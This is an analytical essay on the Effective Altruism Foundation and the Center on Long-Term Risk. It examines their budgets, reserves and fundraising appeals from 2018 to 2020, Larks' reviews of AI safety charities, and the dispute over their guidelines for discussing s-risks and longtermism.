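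The foundation-wide totals don't help either. In 2020 the Swiss foundation spent €8.6 million, of which €6.7 million was grants, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Standard form publication requirement General ANBI*, a disclosure form for Dutch donors. Most of that grant money was donations that the foundation passed on to other charities.

Grants don't explain the overspending in 2020. CLR made only CHF 50,400 in grants and scholarships that year, out of total expenses of CHF 1,374,910. The rest comes to about $1.4 million, some 40% above the $994,000 in the plan. CLR hired more researchers than it had budgeted for and paid more for lawyers and accountants. It told the same outside reviewer that it had spent around $1.1 million. That figure doesn't match the accounts, but it may have been an estimate made before the year's books were complete.

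There seems to be no public record of how much the December 2018 and December 2019 appeals raised, so outsiders can't tell whether EAF met its targets. Its reserves fell from $1.4 million in December 2018 to $1,305,000 in early November 2019 and $950,000 in October 2020, but this is only indirect evidence, because each change also reflects most of a year's spending and other income. The project spent CHF 225,899 more than it received in 2019 and CHF 286,468 more in 2020.

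### Large donors and the end of earmarking

Most of EAF's money came from individuals, some of whom had pledged a share of their income. In 2019 EAF also received a grant of $1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as "Research and Operations" in its programme for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. EAF said the money would support research, general operations and grantmaking.

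Spread evenly, the grant was worth $500,000 a year, half of EAF's 2020 budget. It shifted some of EAF's dependence from a few individuals to one institution, whose funding would end after two years unless it renewed the grant. EAF did not say whether its $1,305,000 in reserves included any part of the grant that had yet to arrive. If a second payment of $500,000 was still due and EAF had left it out, that payment alone would have been more than twice the $185,000 target.

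The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) abolished earmarking in late 2018. In 2016, donors had earmarked CHF 372,375, or 30% of all donations, according to the accounts on EAF's transparency page. Only 14% of the earmarked money went to FRI, while the poker fundraising project and Sentience Politics, an animal advocacy project then still inside EAF, each received more than twice as much.

EAF gave half of the unearmarked money, CHF 438,622, to FRI, its research arm. FRI was therefore funded mainly by donations left to EAF's judgement, while donors who earmarked their gifts mostly chose something else. Some of the researchers' supporters may have trusted EAF and seen no need to earmark. Still, once EAF had decided to concentrate on research, ending the option to earmark removed a source of money for other work, and also a way for small donors to signal disagreement.

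In 2017 EAF conceded that earmarking would "frequently" make a difference. Earmarking was most likely to matter for processing tax-deductible gifts and for work on development aid, which were among the first things EAF would cut if money ran short. By 2019 EAF was offering a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants, to donors who shared its values and gave at least $100,000 over two years. Large donors could therefore still influence where their money went after small donors had lost that option.

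### The EAF Fund

In 2019 the EAF Fund, from which EAF paid outside researchers, held its first open application round and made six grants totaling $221,306, an average of about $37,000. It still had $600,000, enough to continue at that pace for more than two and a half years without new donations.

The unfilled grantmaking post was one reason, and a shortage of suitable grant applicants may have been another. At the end of 2018 EAF was unsure how much good work there was to fund outside the organisation, and two years later CLR said it had found general application rounds "not to be very valuable so far".

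This undermined a sensible rule. EAF had said in 2018 that if its reserves exceeded 24 months at the end of a quarter, it would "very strongly consider" moving the surplus into the fund, so that donors need not worry about giving EAF too much. But the surplus would have gone to a fund that already had too much money. Given these numbers, EAF's advice in December 2019 to give to EAF rather than the fund was reasonable, although EAF stood to gain from it.

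The fund hardly shrank afterwards. It made three grants in 2020, all to help junior researchers develop their skills, and still had $576,879 at the end of November.

### The appeal of December 2020

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked for much more a year later. Its budget for 2021 was $1,830,000 for 13.7 full-time posts, almost double the plan for 2020, and its reserves of $950,000 would last little more than six months. CLR set a target of $550,000 to reach 12 months of reserves and a stretch goal of $1.5 million to reach 18. If it had kept the 24-month standard of 2018, it would have needed to ask for about $2.7 million.

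A new donor, the Swiss foundation Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), had agreed to pay 15% of CLR's costs, about $275,000 for 2021. This explains why CLR's 12-month target was below $880,000, the full year's budget minus reserves. CLR had to find the remaining $1,555,500 of its budget, and on this basis its reserves would last 7.3 months, which matches the figure it published. The funding gaps for its two targets then come to about $605,000 and $1.38 million, roughly what it asked for.

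The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) gives a partial record of this appeal. The page has the label "Successfully completed!" and lists 28 gifts, without a total. They add up to roughly $140,000, a quarter of the target, and the six largest make up about four fifths of that sum. Bigger donors may have given privately, so the label could still be accurate.

CERR had about $45 million, enough to cover CLR's entire budget for more than twenty years. All of it was committed to reducing s-risks, and CLR's staff advised CERR on grants. CLR described the 15% as roughly CERR's "fair share", which left other donors with a reason to give. But CLR did not explain how the two had arrived at that share, or whether CERR would pay more if the appeal fell short. This information was probably more important to someone deciding whether to send CLR $1,000 than the number of months in the reserve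 target.

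## How outsiders judged the foundation: Larks' reviews and the communication guidelines

Donors who wanted an independent opinion could read the reviews by Larks, a pseudonymous investor who had compared AI safety charities on the EA Forum every December since 2016. EAF reported its spending to Larks. The 2018 review covered more than a dozen organisations and won a prize from the forum, so EAF could expect many potential donors to see its entry.

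### How Larks compared the charities

Larks compared reviewing the organisations to a securities analyst's work. For each one, Larks read the papers it had made public over the past year and weighed them against its budget. The weighing was subjective, and Larks admitted failing to make choosing charities a science. This method gives a rough idea of average cost-effectiveness, or how much good research each dollar has bought so far, but a donor would rather know what the next dollar will buy, which may be quite different.

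Larks estimated how urgently each charity needed donations by dividing its cash and promised grants by its budget for the coming year. If two charities had equally good papers, the one with six months of reserves needed a donation more than the one with two years.

Larks gave papers more weight than workshops or outreach because papers are much easier to measure. Larks also thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers, mainly through good technical work. General strategy papers got less credit because few had changed Larks' views lately. This put FRI at a disadvantage, because a good part of its work was "macrostrategy", the study of which broad developments matter most for the long-term future.

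Larks had friends at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other groups, but not really at EAF. Readers who worried about bias were told by Larks to give extra weight to the groups where Larks had no friends. EAF saw a draft of its entry before Larks published it in 2018.

### The verdicts from 2018 to 2020

Larks reviewed four FRI papers in 2018. Caspar Oesterheld had worked out which theories of rational choice describe the behaviour of AI systems trained by reward. Larks found this interesting and was surprised that nobody seemed to have looked into it. Larks also explained Baumann's surrogate goals in some detail, and objected only to the "attacker-hostile" kind, because an attacker would surely ignore them.

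The other two papers got more mixed reviews. Larks thought Sotala and Gloor's article on astronomical suffering covered the possibilities well but paid too little attention to other bad outcomes. In the other paper, Sotala argued that cooperative habits among today's AI developers might carry over to the developers of much more powerful systems. Larks objected that it was unclear how to create those habits. Larks didn't call any of the four papers "excellent", a label given that year to papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford.

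Larks was harsher about FRI's ethics. FRI had previously leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which Larks called "an absurd and potentially dangerous doctrine". Larks was somewhat less worried because of FRI's research on why people should cooperate with those who hold other values.

Sotala replied in the comments that negative utilitarianism was the most extreme view at FRI, that many of his colleagues rejected it, and that he had moved away from it. He also pointed to arguments that preventing extinction may be good even on suffering-focused views, and said FRI did its best to discourage others who shared its concerns from "doing anything stupid".

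Larks wrote the final recommendations in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could form their own opinion first. The decoded 2018 conclusion gives two reasons for not donating to FRI despite its "very interesting work". FRI seemed to have enough money, and Larks was more concerned about "risky unilateral action" there than at other organisations. Larks did not say what that action might be. The traditional objection to negative utilitarianism is that a believer should want to end the world painlessly if they could, which one person could attempt alone.

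A year later Larks had almost nothing to review, because no FRI researcher was the lead author of any work directly relevant to AI alignment. Larks listed *The Evidentialist's Wager* under the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre, and noted that FRI researchers had co-written it. Larks now described suffering-focused ethics as "quite misguided" but thought FRI had approached it thoughtfully.

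In 2018 Larks had worried that gifts meant for AI research might in effect pay for EAF's other work, noting that several wild-animal researchers were still on the team page. By 2019 this worry had also faded, because Larks understood that EAF did basically nothing except FRI's work. This was a slight exaggeration, since EAF still ran its poker fundraising and regranting.

The 2020 edition had three new papers from the renamed CLR:

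- Althaus and Baumann had written a detailed report on the dangers of malevolent people gaining power, an area Larks had not seen much about before.
- Clifton had shown how AI systems that start from different beliefs can end up in a disastrous conflict. In Larks' example, the Saxons wrongly believe that the Vikings are bluffing.
- Clifton and Maxime Riché had studied how separate teams could get their AI systems to learn to cooperate, and had run some experiments.

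Larks praised some of this, repeated that the ethics were misguided, and again recommended other charities.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed in the FRI or CLR entry | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Reserves, in years of spending | about 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Where Larks planned to give | CHAI, GCRI, individual researchers | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, Long-Term Future Fund | CHAI, Long-Term Future Fund, probably BERI |

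The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a technical research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small group that studies many kinds of disaster, and Ought tested ways of breaking hard questions into pieces that people can check. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports university researchers, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to small projects that individual donors would have trouble finding. FRI and CLR don't appear in the conclusions for 2019 or 2020.

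Financial reserves can't have been the main reason Larks didn't donate to EAF. CHAI had about two years of reserves in 2018, more than EAF, and Larks gave to it anyway. By 2020 CLR's reserves had fallen to 0.6 years, compared with 1.8 for CHAI and 2.1 for MIRI, so CLR had become one of the stronger candidates by Larks' own measure of urgency. Larks' opinion of the research and the ethics behind it must have mattered more.

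### What the reviews missed

Under Larks' method, EAF got no credit for its 2019 workshops, internal papers and grants. The FRI entry also leaves out the post on commitment races by Kokotajlo, an EAF Fund grantee. A foundation that works partly by paying and advising people elsewhere will look unproductive if a reviewer counts only its own staff's papers.

Clifton's research agenda, EAF's main written product of the period, came out too late for the 2019 review. The 2020 entry on CLR covered newer papers instead, so neither entry evaluated the agenda.

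The fall from four papers to none is also less steep than it looks, because two of the four, one by Oesterheld and one by Sotala and Gloor, date from 2017. FRI was already publishing little in 2018, before the new strategy had much time to take effect.

But EAF largely agreed with Larks about the result, since it counted the shortage of finished writing among its own mistakes.

Larks had already faced the problem of judging unseen work with MIRI, which had decided in 2018 to keep most of its results secret. Secrecy might be necessary for dangerous discoveries, but outsiders can't tell an organisation that is withholding results from one that has found nothing publishable. Larks had donated to MIRI for years and stopped. EAF's papers were mostly unfinished rather than secret, so EAF could solve the problem more simply, by finishing them. A donor who applied Larks' standard consistently would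 have waited for the finished papers before giving.

### How much money is enough

Larks was sceptical of reserves as large as those EAF aimed for. Money in the bank could be paying for research now, and an organisation with large reserves can "go rogue" because it no longer has to convince donors of its value. The second danger is real for a charity with a controversial mission, although EAF could hardly ignore its few large donors.

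In 2018 Larks thought a year of reserves was plenty. A reader objected that a charity with one annual fundraiser and a 12-month reserve would come close to bankruptcy every year, whereas one with 18 months would have half a year to find a solution if the fundraiser went badly. Larks agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable, and in 2019 was skeptical only of charities that wanted much more than that.

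EAF's appeal for 2019 was weak by this standard. It already had 18 months of reserves, so the entire $400,000 it sought would have been above Larks' threshold. The basic target a year later was within the threshold, but about $515,000 of the $700,000 stretch goal exceeded it.

Larks' figures suggest that even EAF's basic target of $185,000 was a little high. EAF counted $1,305,000 in reserves in early November 2019, while Larks counted $1,430,000 in cash and pledges. By Larks' count, EAF needed only about $61,000 more to have 18 months of reserves, a third of what it asked for. The counts may differ because EAF left out some pledges or because gifts arrived after its count.

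### Questions from readers

The forum reader who asked what set EAF's research apart also wanted evidence that it was useful. They had seen EAF's work do well in an AI alignment competition, but thought it might be essentially impossible to show the quality of research to people without technical training. One paper can be far more valuable than another, and the difference may not become clear for years.

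The Effective Altruism Foundation replied with three pieces of evidence. Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, had liked a talk on s-risks by Max Daniel. GPI had cited several FRI publications in its research agenda. Researchers at other organisations had usually given positive feedback in person.

All of this shows that some informed people found the work interesting, but it doesn't show that the work had solved anything. The citations are the strongest evidence because they are easy to check and GPI's academics had no need to flatter EAF. EAF also volunteered the criticism it had received, that its research was often too long and broad and that its presentation might strike people as absurd before they had considered the arguments. It was working on this but expected improvement to take some time to show.

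The same reader asked what EAF had learned from its unsuccessful talks with wealthy philanthropists. EAF said it should have agreed on a clear plan with regular check-ins from the start. It also said it should have spent less time promoting effective altruism and more time explaining how its ideas could help with the problems the philanthropists already cared about.

Commenting on EAF's plans for 2020, another reader asked whether suffering could reach an astronomical scale without artificial minds. Vollmer answered that EAF also gave some weight to dangers nobody had thought of. He found it hard to imagine future technology in enough detail to plan around particular scenarios. EAF therefore preferred measures that might help in many scenarios, such as better methods of bargaining and a future with fewer competing powers. The second goal is contestable, because having fewer powers reduces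 conflict but also leaves fewer checks on whoever is in charge.

### Two sets of guidelines

EAF had to take Larks' fear of "risky unilateral action" seriously because it wanted to work with people who shared that fear. Until 2018, effective altruists worried about s-risks and those worried about extinction had collaborated little, although both groups studied AI. EAF had already responded to criticism by doing less public advocacy for its moral views and more research. In 2019 it also tried to change how both groups wrote about the future.

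Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) for people who want to protect a flourishing future. He advised authors to go out of their way to highlight beliefs and priorities that matter to the suffering-focused community, such as the possibility that humanity survives but creates a terrible future. The document went to staff at several organisations and a handful of other writers. It was not meant for publication, and sharing it required Open Philanthropy's permission.

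The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) addressed the other side, authors with a pessimistic view of the future, in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019). It wanted them to stress cooperation and moral uncertainty, concentrate on practical questions where possible, and think about how others might misread them. It considered this the responsibility of anyone who writes on the subject. One reason was that EAF wanted people who came to care about s-risks through its writings to share its commitment against violence. Another was that cooperation would bring large gains to both sides.

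EAF hoped the guidelines would lead outside experts to contribute more to its research and popular introductions to effective altruism to mention s-risks more often. It cited the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, as an example of better representation. EAF also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned its grant from Open Philanthropy in that context.

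### Was the bargain fair?

A reader of the plans for 2020 thought the exchange was lopsided, because people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to fear a future full of suffering and so give up little by mentioning that risk. EAF, by contrast, asked authors to present the best arguments against their own moral views and, where appropriate, to say that these arguments were widely accepted in effective altruism.

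Under EAF's guidelines, an author who argues that no amount of happiness can make up for torture should consider citing philosophers who disagree. On the reader's account, an author who argues for preventing extinction so that trillions of happy people can exist should mention that the future might also contain terrible suffering, but could leave out the view that creating happy people does no good in itself. The first author is therefore encouraged to acknowledge ethical disagreement, while the second only has to acknowledge a practical risk.

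Vollmer replied that the two documents were fairly similar. Both recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side, while letting authors state their own views honestly. He thought balanced writing would also persuade more people, and said that EAF's recent workshops and drafts had attracted much more interest than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics.

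He conceded, though, that Beckstead's guidelines gave s-risks and flawed futures as examples, but not suffering-focused views. The reader was therefore right that the two sides made different kinds of concessions. The deal was a poor one for spreading a moral view, but EAF had decided that research on s-risks was more pressing, and for that purpose it gained allies while giving up little. There is also a reason to ask one side to take more care, since a careless argument that the future is not worth having could encourage someone to do something terrible.

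The reader, who had come to think the arrangement might be fair, asked whether an author could still argue against working on extinction risks. Vollmer thought that seemed fine. He was more hesitant about advocating voluntary human extinction, because it might inspire riskier writing and because a lot depended on framing and context.

Simon Knutsson made a much more serious accusation. He was a philosophy student who had worked at FRI and had written a rebuttal of the essay against negative utilitarianism that Larks recommended. He considered the grant and the two guidelines, neither of which was public when he wrote, perhaps the most important example of troublesome work behind the scenes in effective altruism. He said such work included censoring research and suppressing debate.

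Knutsson also sent EAF detailed questions about who had influenced its text. The September 2019 version suggested works that authors could cite for alternative moral views, including one by Beckstead. Knutsson asked whether Beckstead or other outsiders had expressed opinions on which works to suggest. The question was reasonable, because Beckstead was an employee of EAF's new funder and was working with EAF on how to write about ethics.

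EAF gave two slightly different accounts of how the documents came about. In its guidelines, it wrote that Beckstead had produced his in response. In its year-end post, it wrote that it had developed the guidelines with him. Neither account shows that the grant depended on the guidelines, and EAF mostly advised authors to "consider" doing something, which falls well short of censorship. But Knutsson did not invent the connection to funding, since EAF itself had presented the grant as a sign of the interest it hoped to create. Writers who wanted a job or a grant from EAF also had a good reason to follow its advice.

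EAF accepted part of the criticism. It published its guidelines in December 2019, after some members of the community asked for transparency, and admitted that it should have done so sooner. It also said it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied. Vollmer told the reader that most of the feedback had been positive, but this means less if EAF had not asked widely enough. He promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 and to change or discontinue the guidelines if necessary, but he had left by then.
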